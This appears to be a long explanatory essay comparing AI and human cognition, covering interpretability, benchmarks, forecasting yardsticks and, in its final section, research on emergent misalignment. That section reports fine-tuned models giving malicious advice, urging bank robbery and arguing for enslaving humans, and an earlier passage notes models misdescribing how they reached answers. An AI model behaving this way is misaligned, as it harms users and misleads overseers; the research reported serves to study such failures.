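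Muttenthaler and colleagues found that vision networks often matched people on fine distinctions but not on broad ones, such as between animals and food. The deep linear network learned broad distinctions first, and a difference in training may explain why. That network had to output properties that animals share, whereas developers train many vision networks on separate labels. Training on separate labels penalises confusing a spaniel with a terrier as much as confusing it with a truck, so it does less to make the network group animals together.

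The researchers used people's judgments to change this. They had millions of odd-one-out answers, but these covered fewer than two thousand kinds of object. They first trained a strong vision network to fit the answers, adjusting only a small added part to preserve what the network had already learned. They then used this "teacher" to generate answers to new questions about a far larger collection of pictures, and trained other networks to reproduce those answers.

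The retrained networks matched people's answers to new questions better, including broad ones, and tended to be uncertain where people were. They were also better at learning new categories from a few examples and at recognising objects in unfamiliar kinds of picture. The improvement on these other tasks suggests that people's broad categories are useful to a network.

The method makes a network arrange its concepts more as people do, but it relies on millions of questions about which picture doesn't belong, and children don't learn that way. The experiment doesn't show whether the retrained networks also process pictures in a more human way.

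### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that the model gets the same answer as a schoolchild but uses a different method.

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the raw activations hard to interpret. The researchers therefore built a stand-in for parts of the model, made of features that each respond to something recognisable, such as a number near 60 or a number ending in 9. They mapped how these features influenced one another in producing the answer. They then suppressed or strengthened some features in the original model and checked that its output changed as the map predicted.

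The model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other dealt only with the last digits and found that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Later features combined the two results to get the correct answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

The estimate can be a few units out without changing the answer, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart. But an estimate of 89 would have been closer to 85 than to 95, and the model would probably have answered 85. At school, a child learns to add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry 1 and then add the tens. A child who forgets to carry also gets 85, but for a different reason, so a shared mistake doesn't show that two learners work the same way.

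When the researchers asked the model how it got its answer, it described the school method, including carrying the 1. It had apparently learned to add and to explain addition separately. A model trained to predict text can learn any method that gets sums right, but it learns to explain them by imitating explanations people wrote. Shah and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning can also misrepresent how it reached its answer.

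People also misdescribe their own thinking. In a 2005 experiment on "choice blindness", participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly handed them the other photograph. Many didn't notice and explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. Adults don't always add by the school method either. To add 36 and 59, many would add 60 to 36 and take away 1. The model's procedure clearly differs from what children are taught, but we know less about how much it differs from what practised adults do.

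The model worked differently from both Ana and Bo. It didn't carry, but it didn't simply recall the sum either. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in other settings, such as predicting the year of a journal volume, so the model had learned a small piece of arithmetic that it could reuse. The stand-in used for tracing only approximates the model, and the researchers say they got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

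### A workspace in a language model

Other researchers have looked for similarities in how whole systems are organised. According to global workspace theory, a leading theory of consciousness, many specialised processes run in the brain without our noticing. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace that all these processes can use, and this is the information we can report and reason with. A practised driver can change gear while thinking about dinner because only the thoughts about dinner need the workspace.

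Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report something similar in Claude models. They began by looking for anything inside the model that it was ready to put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a slight change in the activations h would change the final layer, either at the same token or at a later one, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

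J = E[∂h_final / ∂h_layer].

The researchers' tool, which they call the Jacobian lens, multiplies a layer's activations by J and then applies the step that normally turns the final layer into words. The result is a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce. A few words on the list are strongly active at any moment, and combinations of the corresponding activation patterns make up what the researchers call the J-space.

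In one test, researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the J-space, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, these swaps changed the answer as intended in 70 percent of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

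Other tasks didn't depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model answered French when asked what language the passage was in, and it named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so the information that guided its writing was evidently available by another path.

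Removing the most active J-space patterns reduced the model's accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero, but it could still judge the mood of a text and pick out answers in a passage. It also did much better at mathematics problems when it could write out the steps, as people do when a calculation is too long to hold in mind. It is hard to decide which tasks count as automatic. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define them as tasks that don't need the J-space, but that definition would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space true whatever the experiments found.

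They also report three "structural signatures", ways the J-space is built like a workspace regardless of what the model uses it for. Its contents are meaningful only in the middle layers, from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the model. Its capacity is small, with about 25 patterns active at once, accounting for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. Its patterns also connect with more of the model's earlier and later parts than other patterns do, as expected of information that many processes share.

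Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the model has the brain's architecture. In the brain, signals circulate between regions and sustain one another, while a language model passes information through its layers once for each token. Gurnee and colleagues also found no clearly separate specialised processes in the model for a workspace to connect.

Anthropic invited other researchers to comment before publication. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, responded enthusiastically in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They point out that people can hold only three or four items in mind, far fewer than 25. The difference may be smaller, because several words can belong to one idea, and later analyses put the number of ideas at about six. Dehaene and Naccache also asked for evidence of ignition, the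 sudden all-or-nothing way in which a stimulus enters human awareness. The Anthropic team then gave models blends of two countries' names as input. Early layers represented the two countries in proportion to the blend, but from the start of the middle band the activations settled sharply on one country.

In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues accept that some of the model's representations are specially available for reasoning and report. They are less sure that these form a single workspace, because separate mechanisms might make some representations available for arithmetic and others for stories. The Jacobian lens also selects patterns by their effect on later words, so it is less surprising that these patterns have wide influence.

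The third commentator, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, repeated the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He considers the central claim replicated, but his detailed results were mixed. Replacing concepts had a weak effect on what the model reported, and the bands of layers were less distinct. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, and the tests with poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks a weaker model or mistakes in his tests could explain this. He is persuaded that models have a working memory for intermediate results, but doesn't judge whether it resembles the brain's workspace.

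If the finding holds, models resemble brains in their organisation even though nobody designed them to. The workspace is already present after pretraining, before developers turn the model into an assistant. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that brains and models may have reached a common solution to flexible reasoning. Training on text may also contribute to the resemblance, since people write down what is in their own workspaces but seldom describe processes outside them, such as how they keep their balance.

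Infants show signs of a workspace before they can say more than a few words. In 2013, Sid Kouider, Dehaene and colleagues briefly showed faces to infants and recorded their brain activity. One-year-olds had a late response once a face was visible for long enough, much as adults do, and five-month-olds had a weaker, slower one. The Jacobian lens finds only what a model can put into words, mostly single words, so it can't show whether a model has anything like the workspace of a child who hasn't yet learned to speak.

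## The order in which machines gained abilities, and whether human yardsticks predict it

Researchers have built AI systems since the 1950s, so there is a long record of which abilities machines gained first. The record covers many separate systems, but forecasters often read it as if it showed one mind growing up. They ask what sort of person could do what a machine does, and expect the machine to soon do whatever else that person can. By this reasoning, a machine that does research mathematics should soon be able to clear a table, because mathematicians can.

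### Two orders side by side

The table lists six abilities in the order in which machines gained them. The human ages are rough.

| Ability | When people usually gain it | When machines gained it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Rules at about 6 | Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Go | Rules at about 6 or 7 | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a leading professional, in 2016 |
| Fluent language | Conversation at 3 or 4 | GPT-3 wrote passable articles in 2020 |
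| Programming | Later childhood, if at all | Codex solved 29 percent of a set of short exercises at the first try in 2021; models now do much professional coding |
| Research mathematics | Mid-twenties, for very few | 2026 |
| Housework | Simple chores at 4 or 5 | Partly, in 2026, often with a person steering |

The rank correlation between the two orders is about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. So on this list, machines neither followed the human order nor reversed it. Leaving out housework raises the correlation to about 0.7. One entry makes that much difference because there are only six, so the result depends heavily on which tasks were chosen. Narayanan's objection to Moravec's paradox, that nobody has drawn a fair sample of tasks, applies equally to claims that machines develop in the human order.

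The standards also differ from row to row. A six-year-old needs only to know how the pieces move, while the machine had to beat the world champion. If a machine, like a child, has to do only simple chores, then machines could do housework before they mastered Go, since robot vacuum cleaners went on sale in 2002.

What machines could learn from may be a better guide to the order in which they gained abilities. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how machines handle unfamiliar problems, gives two conditions under which today's reasoning models can automate a field. Their training must have covered the field's knowledge well, and there must be an exact way to check their answers. Programming and much of mathematics meet both conditions. Chess and Go met the second long before language models existed, because the rules settle who has won. Housework meets neither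 very well, since few recordings capture how hard a hand grips a wet plate, and a program that checks whether a bed is properly made is difficult to write. This explanation fits the list better than human age does, but explaining an order afterwards is easier than predicting it.

### Robots at the end of 2026

The most impressive recent figures for robots come from factories. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and instructions into movements. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), a humanoid robot running this model worked on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. It picked metal brackets out of bins and put them on trays in the order each car needed, succeeding 96 percent of the time. DeepMind also tested the model on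 more than 200 laboratory tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box. These figures all come from DeepMind itself.

A 96 percent success rate is less impressive for a chore with many steps. If clearing a table takes twenty steps and each goes right 96 percent of the time, the robot finishes without a mistake only 44 percent of the time. It must therefore be able to notice and correct its mistakes, as DeepMind says the factory robot sometimes did.

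Homes are harder for robots than factories because objects in them get moved around. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a test by MIT Technology Review of Tau Robotics, a San Francisco company whose staff steer cleaning robots remotely. On the first visit, the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left early. The second visit went better, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. The company says the robot can vacuum and mop alone, but to make a bed it has to copy a person's motions. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reports that experts expect wider adoption to take years.

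Remote control helps separate the limits of a robot's body from those of its software. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes an early press test of NEO, a home humanoid, in which a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled every movement. NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one garment, and it almost fell over while closing the dishwasher. Because an adult was making the decisions, the body and the controls must account for much of the clumsiness. But Tau's robot can make a bed only when a person guides it, so the software is behind as well.

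Robots also gain physical skills in an order that would be strange in a child. The Business Times' *‘My ultimate dream is a bit like The Matrix’* describes the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, where robots sprinted and broke high-jump records. Other robots competed at making beds, and one stopped doing laundry to collect a parcel from the door. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* explains why a robot can learn gymnastics before it can handle a kerb. A simulated robot can repeat a movement a vast number of times in seconds, but if the simulation had no kerbs, the real robot falls at the first one it reaches. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem. More than 60 percent of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research.

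Machines may not lag at housework for long. Hindustan Times also reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model not designed for physical work, can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm. In 2026 language models also caught up very quickly in another area where they had been far behind people.

### Research problems before puzzle games

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI launched in late 2024 with funding from OpenAI. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), which includes an account by a mathematician who wrote some of the problems, reports that models solved 2 percent of them at launch. The organisers expected the set to remain difficult for years and scores to stay below 5 percent, but scores reached 10 to 25 percent within months. Epoch then invited thirty mathematicians to Berkeley to write a harder level, Tier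 4, with problems suited to an advanced postdoctoral researcher.

*AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a system that tries several approaches to a problem in parallel and reviews its own results. It solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems, or 48 percent. Epoch ran the test, and the developers never saw the problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model inside the system, scored 19 percent alone.

A preview version of the same model scored 0.40 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games that members of the public can solve. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. Each game appears on a grid of coloured cells, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The designers allowed only ideas they regard as core knowledge, such as that objects persist and bounce, and excluded words, numbers and familiar symbols. People can play such games many years before they can do research mathematics,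 but Gemini was much better at the mathematics.

The percentages on the two tests measure different things. On FrontierMath, 19 percent means that the model solved about a fifth of the problems. On ARC-AGI-3, a completed level scores

S = (h/a)²,

where a is the number of actions the player took and h is the number that a fairly efficient person needed. A small bonus for beating that person is capped. A player who takes twice as many actions gets 25 percent, and the testers stop a model that takes five times as many. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a player who completes the first two as efficiently as the reference person and then gets stuck earns (1 + 2)/15, or 20 percent. A score of 0.4 percent is still very poor, but it doesn't mean that the model completed only one level in 250.

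The designers had ten members of the public try each game and kept it only if at least two completed it. People can therefore solve 100 percent of the games, as the foundation states, but the typical tester might have failed some of them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test without interaction, panels of people solved every task but individuals averaged 60 percent.

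By September 2026, the gap had almost gone. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent in the foundation's standard set-up. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 48 percent from May, because Epoch corrected the problems in between. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), Epoch revised 135 of the 350 problems in all four tiers and removed 12. A model can't get credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong, so some of the improvement may have come from the corrections.

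Part of the earlier weakness at puzzle games came from how the foundation ran the test. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI says it was puzzled by the low score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines. The standard set-up carried the model's visible replies from one move to the next but discarded its hidden reasoning. Keeping the reasoning, and compressing long histories instead of cutting them off, roughly tripled the score. Astra scored 99.9 percent with a set-up of this kind.

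TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared this 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent in the standard set-up. In a like-for-like comparison, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a large improvement. Letting a model keep its reasoning is also reasonable, since the human testers didn't have to forget theirs after every move. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, but believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up.

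In the set-up that kept its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. The designers had expected models to need far more exploration than people even once they could finish the games. ARC Prize says that once models have worked out how a game behaves, they generally carry out a solution about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which most of life lacks.

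### Spikes and gaps

Researchers call abilities like these "jagged", meaning that a model is expert at some tasks but fails at others that people find easier. A 2023 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues, which tested 758 management consultants, made the term popular. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it did better work in less time. On another task, chosen because the model was bad at it, those who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

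*The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts two pictures of where this leads. The writer Tomas Pueyo depicts AI as an irregular blob that grows until it covers everything people can do. The data scientist Colin Fraser depicts it as a star whose spikes grow longer while the gaps between them stay deep. The essay favours the star and gives the ARC-AGI-3 games as an example of a gap. Astra's results count against that example, but they don't show that every gap will close as fast, and home robots are still far behind.

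A newer model can also be worse in some ways. *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, describes GPT 6.2 Astra as more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways. This is one user's impression, but developers do train a model for many things at once, and improving one can make another worse.

Fraser's final version of the picture shows human ability as a star too. People read faces effortlessly but struggle to multiply three-digit numbers in their heads. We seldom notice this unevenness because we design jobs, exams and kitchens around it. The unevenness also helps us judge one another. Someone who can explain a contract clause can almost certainly count the words in it, so an employer doesn't test for both, but the same inference can fail with a model.

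Karpathy explains the unevenness by the pressures that shape models, while *ARC-AGI-3* attributes it to knowledge. The paper argues that a model reasons well only where its training covered the subject, whereas human reasoning is not tied to what a person knows about a field. This overstates the difference, because people also reason better about familiar things. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students which cards they must turn over to check a rule. Almost nobody succeeded when the rule was about letters and numbers, but nearly three quarters did when it was about under-age drinking, although the logic was the same. People may need less experience than models before something becomes familiar.

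### Patel's black hole

In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that models have improved mainly because developers give them more and better data, and that they may not have become much better at learning from each example. Companies pay hundreds of experts in each skill to write sample answers and marking schemes, even for polishing Word documents. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student does it once or twice.

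Patel estimates that a leading model trains on close to a million times as much data as an adult has seen. Even if evolution did much of our training, he argues, that can't explain why a pretrained model still needs so much data for each new skill, when a trained programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

Another objection is that people also learn from sights and sounds. Patel replies that blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else. His reply weakens the objection less than he suggests, because deaf people still see, blind people still hear, and both handle objects, which gives them an enormous amount of sensory experience.

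The last objection is that bigger models learn more from the same data, so a network as large as the brain might need no more than a person does. Patel answers with a scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. It is like the one Frank fitted to his small models, with a further term for the number of weights, N:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

D is again the amount of training data, and A and B are constants. The researchers estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. The compute needed for training is roughly proportional to N times D, and for a given amount of compute the loss is lowest when α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β. A/N^α is then 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times B/D^β.

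If the network were infinitely large, the middle term would vanish, and the last term could grow to 1.82 times its size without raising the loss. The last term is inversely proportional to D^0.28, so the network could reach the same loss with 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel rounds this to ten, which is far smaller than the difference between how much data people and models use. The argument is sound for networks that obey this formula, and he concludes that people must be on a different curve.

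Some of his other comparisons are weaker. He says a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving cars needed at least a thousand times as much data as the teenager has taken in since birth. But companies want their cars to crash much less often than teenagers do, and the last few safety improvements require the rarest data. He also says open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and thinks this is because rivals can copy data through a public service more easily than they can copy training methods. Published research and engineers changing jobs could also partly explain why the gap is so small.

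Astra learned unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than most people, which seems to contradict Patel more directly. But the result may be compatible with his argument, which is about how much data it takes to train a model, because Astra's training may have included many similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports signs of this with the earlier tests, where Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for ARC puzzles although the prompt never mentioned it. The designers made the private ARC-AGI-3 games unlike the public ones to limit this kind of help, but nobody outside OpenAI can check what Astra trained on. The foundation's count also leaves out whatever the model does between moves, so it measures experience of the game and not the amount of thinking.

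Patel accepts that inefficient learning may not matter much commercially, because a company can train a model once and use it in billions of conversations. If he is right about data, models will next gain the abilities for which companies can buy or generate enough data, regardless of when children acquire them.

### Task length in human time

Forecasters have nevertheless tried to measure machine progress in human terms. In March 2025 Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, that took from seconds to many hours, and then gave the tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. If t is the time a task takes a person and h is the model's horizon, the chance of success is

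P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the length at which models succeed 80 percent of the time was about a fifth of h, which makes b about 0.86. A model with a one-hour horizon would then complete 14 percent of eight-hour tasks and 95 percent of two-minute ones. For a 99 percent success rate, the formula allows only tasks of about 17 seconds, though few people would trust it that far from the middle of the curve.

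Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour, so that trend predicted a little over three hours a year later. METR measured about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The faster trend since 2024, with a doubling every 89 days by METR's January 2026 figures, would have predicted about seventeen hours. Horizons lengthened, as both trends predicted, but the predicted length depended heavily on which years were used to calculate the trend.

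By May 2026, METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best models reliably. METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above that level were unreliable with those tasks.

The time a task takes people predicts machine performance much less well across different kinds of work. In July 2025 METR found that time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a more extreme case. Its designers wanted people to finish each game within about 20 minutes, while Tier 4 problems are difficult for professional mathematicians. Yet in spring 2026 Gemini did better on the Tier 4 problems.

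### Human cognitive factors

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists explain this pattern with factor analysis, which treats a person's score on each test as a weighted sum of a few underlying abilities and finds the abilities and weights that best reproduce the correlations between tests. The best-known result, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, lists broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and visual processing.

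Dan Hendrycks and colleagues turned this list into a test for machines in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025). They defined AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The test covers ten abilities, each worth 10 percent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories.

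Scores on individual abilities are more informative than the total. The total rose from 27 to 57 percent in about 29 months, and at that pace it would reach 100 in early 2029. But about half of GPT-5's points came from knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, where it had almost no room left to improve. Almost all further gains must come from other abilities, including one that hadn't improved at all, so the past rate is a poor guide to future progress.

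Human factors are also hard to apply to machines because the theory is based on how abilities vary together among people, who have similar brains and schooling. The same abilities may not go together in a machine. People who are excellent at mathematics can almost always form lasting memories, but language models that are excellent at it usually can't. The ten abilities are therefore a good checklist of what a machine lacks compared with an adult, but they can't be used to predict which gap will close next. They also leave out physical movement, so a system could score 100 percent without being able to do a task such as making a bed.

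### A lifetime of computation

Another yardstick ignores abilities altogether and measures computation. In a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra considered whether training it would take as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and one allows 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, the total is

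10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations.

Running the calculation backwards gives a model an "age". Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which the brain would perform in ten years. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, which the brain would need more than 600 years to perform. GPT-3 wrote more fluently than most ten-year-olds but made mistakes about everyday objects that few of them would make, and GPT-4 was not like a person of any age.

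The brain's speed is also very uncertain. Joseph Carlsmith, whose estimate Cotra used, thought anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second was plausible. GPT-3's age would be a thousand years at the slowest of those speeds and five weeks at the fastest.

Cotra gave this anchor only 5 percent of the weight in her forecast, and most of the rest went to estimates that required far more computation. The first widely useful chatbots appeared at a level of computation within about a factor of 100 of this anchor, which is no worse than one might expect from such a crude estimate. But a single total for a whole mind can't be used to predict the order in which machines gain abilities, such as whether they will do laundry before topology, and Cotra didn't offer it for that purpose.

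### Can people tell where a model will fail?

The consultants who trusted GPT-4 with the wrong task had guessed its abilities from what they had seen it do, as people do with a new colleague. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied such guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They showed people how a question had been answered and asked whether this changed their expectations about another question. From about 19,000 examples covering 79 tasks, they found that people generalise in fairly consistent ways, which a program could learn to predict. But the models often didn't perform as people expected. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people would choose to give them. A good answer to a difficult question made people too confident that the model would answer other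 questions correctly.

Human ideas of difficulty do predict models' mistakes to some extent. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested several families of models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information. Models made more mistakes on questions that people expected to be harder, but no level of difficulty was so low that users could rely on the answers. The newer models in each family also declined fewer questions and gave more wrong answers instead, many of which people checking them failed to notice. All these models are now old, so the error rates are out of date, but the study shows why a model that does better on easier questions on average still isn't safe to trust on an easy question.

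In 2025 Zhou and another group replaced the single scale of difficulty with eighteen, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. The scales include how much reasoning, attention, and knowledge of various fields a question requires. A language model uses written definitions to rate each question on every scale. The researchers then look at which ratings the model being tested can handle, and train a simple program to predict its success on new questions. A question about an obscure treaty might rate high on knowledge and low on reasoning, while a puzzle about seating guests might do the reverse. The program can therefore make quite different predictions for the two questions, even if people find them equally hard.

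The program predicted the results of well-known models, including GPT-4o, with about 88 percent accuracy. For comparison, if a model answers 80 percent of questions correctly, always predicting success would be right 80 percent of the time. A more informative result is that the method did better than programs that learned to predict success directly from the text of a question, especially on unfamiliar kinds of task.

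Such predictions can help researchers choose what to ask a model they have already tested, but not foresee what its successor will be able to do. They also depend on how the model is used. The demands of the ARC-AGI-3 games were the same in every set-up, but Astra's best score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent when it could keep its reasoning between moves.

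## What similarity or difference means for controlling advanced systems

Misjudging how a model will behave when it acts on its own may have consequences that are much harder to undo than misjudging what it can do, which usually leads to a wrong answer. Developers therefore want to know in advance whether an advanced system will follow instructions, tell the truth and leave its safeguards alone. They teach by example, read the reasoning behind a decision and judge character from conduct, all methods that come from dealing with people. Each relies on the model resembling a person in a particular way.

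### Teaching values by example

A mother who tells her son not to hit his sister relies on him to work out that he mustn't bite her either, because he knows that bites hurt too. Developers who train a model on a few thousand examples of good answers similarly rely on it to extend those examples as they would. But many rules fit the examples, and the model could learn a much cruder one than they intended, such as refusing any request that contains the word "steal". It would then pass tests that resemble its training but fail when someone asks for help with a theft without using that word.

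Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, tested how far such teaching spreads. They started with a small model, Mistral 7B, that they had trained only to be helpful. When asked whether morning or night is better for robbing a convenience store, such a model discusses traffic and security cameras. The researchers had another model criticise and rewrite answers like this according to a constitution, a written set of principles, and then trained the small model on the rewrites. They used four constitutions, based on good consequences, moral duties, virtues and obedience to humans.

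Each model received 500 examples of ordinary helpfulness and 500 about safety. In the narrow versions, all the safety examples concerned either harassment or illegal acts. The researchers removed harassment examples that also involved weapons, and illegal-act examples that also involved misinformation, so they could test the models on subjects missing from the examples. The narrow models still did significantly better than the original on a broad range of harmful requests, including those on the missing subjects. They also picked up the outlook behind their examples. A model trained on a few hundred consequentialist answers agreed more with consequentialist statements than with statements about duty.

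This is good evidence that a model can extend moral examples well beyond their subject. But it was compared with a model that had no safety training, which is easy to outperform. The constitutions' ranking also differed between narrow training and training that covered every kind of harm. A developer who chooses a method by its results on familiar requests may therefore choose one that works poorly on unfamiliar ones.

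### Bad examples spread too

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that the effects of bad examples can spread just as widely. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and argued for enslaving humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that this didn't happen when the code was secure, or when the requests presented the insecure code as teaching material.

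Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) reproduced the effect and also produced it by training models on bad advice about health, law, money and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues suspect that this training strengthened something the model already had, because a reward carries so little information.

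Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured how often emergent misalignment occurs in four open models. They trained each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and had another language model grade the replies. Between 17 and 35 percent of the replies were misaligned. After training on good answers in the same fields, the rate was never above 0.42 percent, or one reply in 240.

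### A cast of learned characters

Wang and colleagues attribute these results to the characters, or personas, that a model learns to imitate in pretraining, from doctors to con men and cartoon villains. In their account, training on sabotaged code makes the model more likely to answer as the sort of character who would write it, and so to show that character's other habits.

A simplified calculation shows why a few examples could have such a large effect, and why the teaching material didn't. Suppose the model's output reflects a mixture of an honest assistant and a saboteur, and each example changes their relative weight as evidence would:

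new odds of saboteur = old odds × P(answer | saboteur) / P(answer | honest assistant).

Suppose the odds that an assistant is a saboteur rather than honest start at 1 to 99, and a saboteur writes insecure code 90 percent of the time while an honest assistant does so 5 percent of the time. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds by 18, so after two of them the probability that the assistant is a saboteur is 77 percent. If a teacher has asked for an example of insecure code, an honest assistant is as likely as a saboteur to supply it, so the odds don't change. Real training adjusts weights gradually over thousands of examples, but the same reasoning explains why the purpose of the code matters as well as the code itself.

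Wang and colleagues looked for these characters by breaking GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features and finding the ones that became more active after the bad training. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona", is normally active on quotes from morally dubious characters. Several of the other features involve sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic-persona feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the badly trained models. In some reasoning models, the chain of thought even included mentions of a "bad boy" persona.

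Vetter and colleagues obtained similar results in the open models. Strengthening one feature in the largest model made 62 percent of its answers misaligned, while strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. They then searched a million web pages for text that activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on those pages didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material caused it in up to about 10 percent of replies. It is unclear whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written wording made the difference. The researchers had no access to the models' pretraining data, so they haven't shown that such stories created the features.

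*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the bad training also damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. This could happen alongside a switch in character, but the two problems need different remedies. A model that has switched characters may only need to switch back, while one that can no longer keep them distinct may have to relearn how.

### Is this how people generalise?

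Emergent misalignment looks rather human at first. People who read that a man poisoned his neighbour's dog will expect him to lie about it and to cheat at cards. People also judge an act by its purpose, and purpose seems to matter for the models too, since they respond differently to sabotage and teaching material.

But inferring someone else's character is different from changing one's own. An apprentice taught the wrong tyre pressures will give dangerous advice about tyres, but he won't start recommending bank robbery. Real people are also less consistent than villains in stories. In the 1920s the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, and found that dishonesty in one situation was a fairly weak predictor of dishonesty in another. The models seem to generalise much more like people reading about a character than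 like people learning a bad habit.

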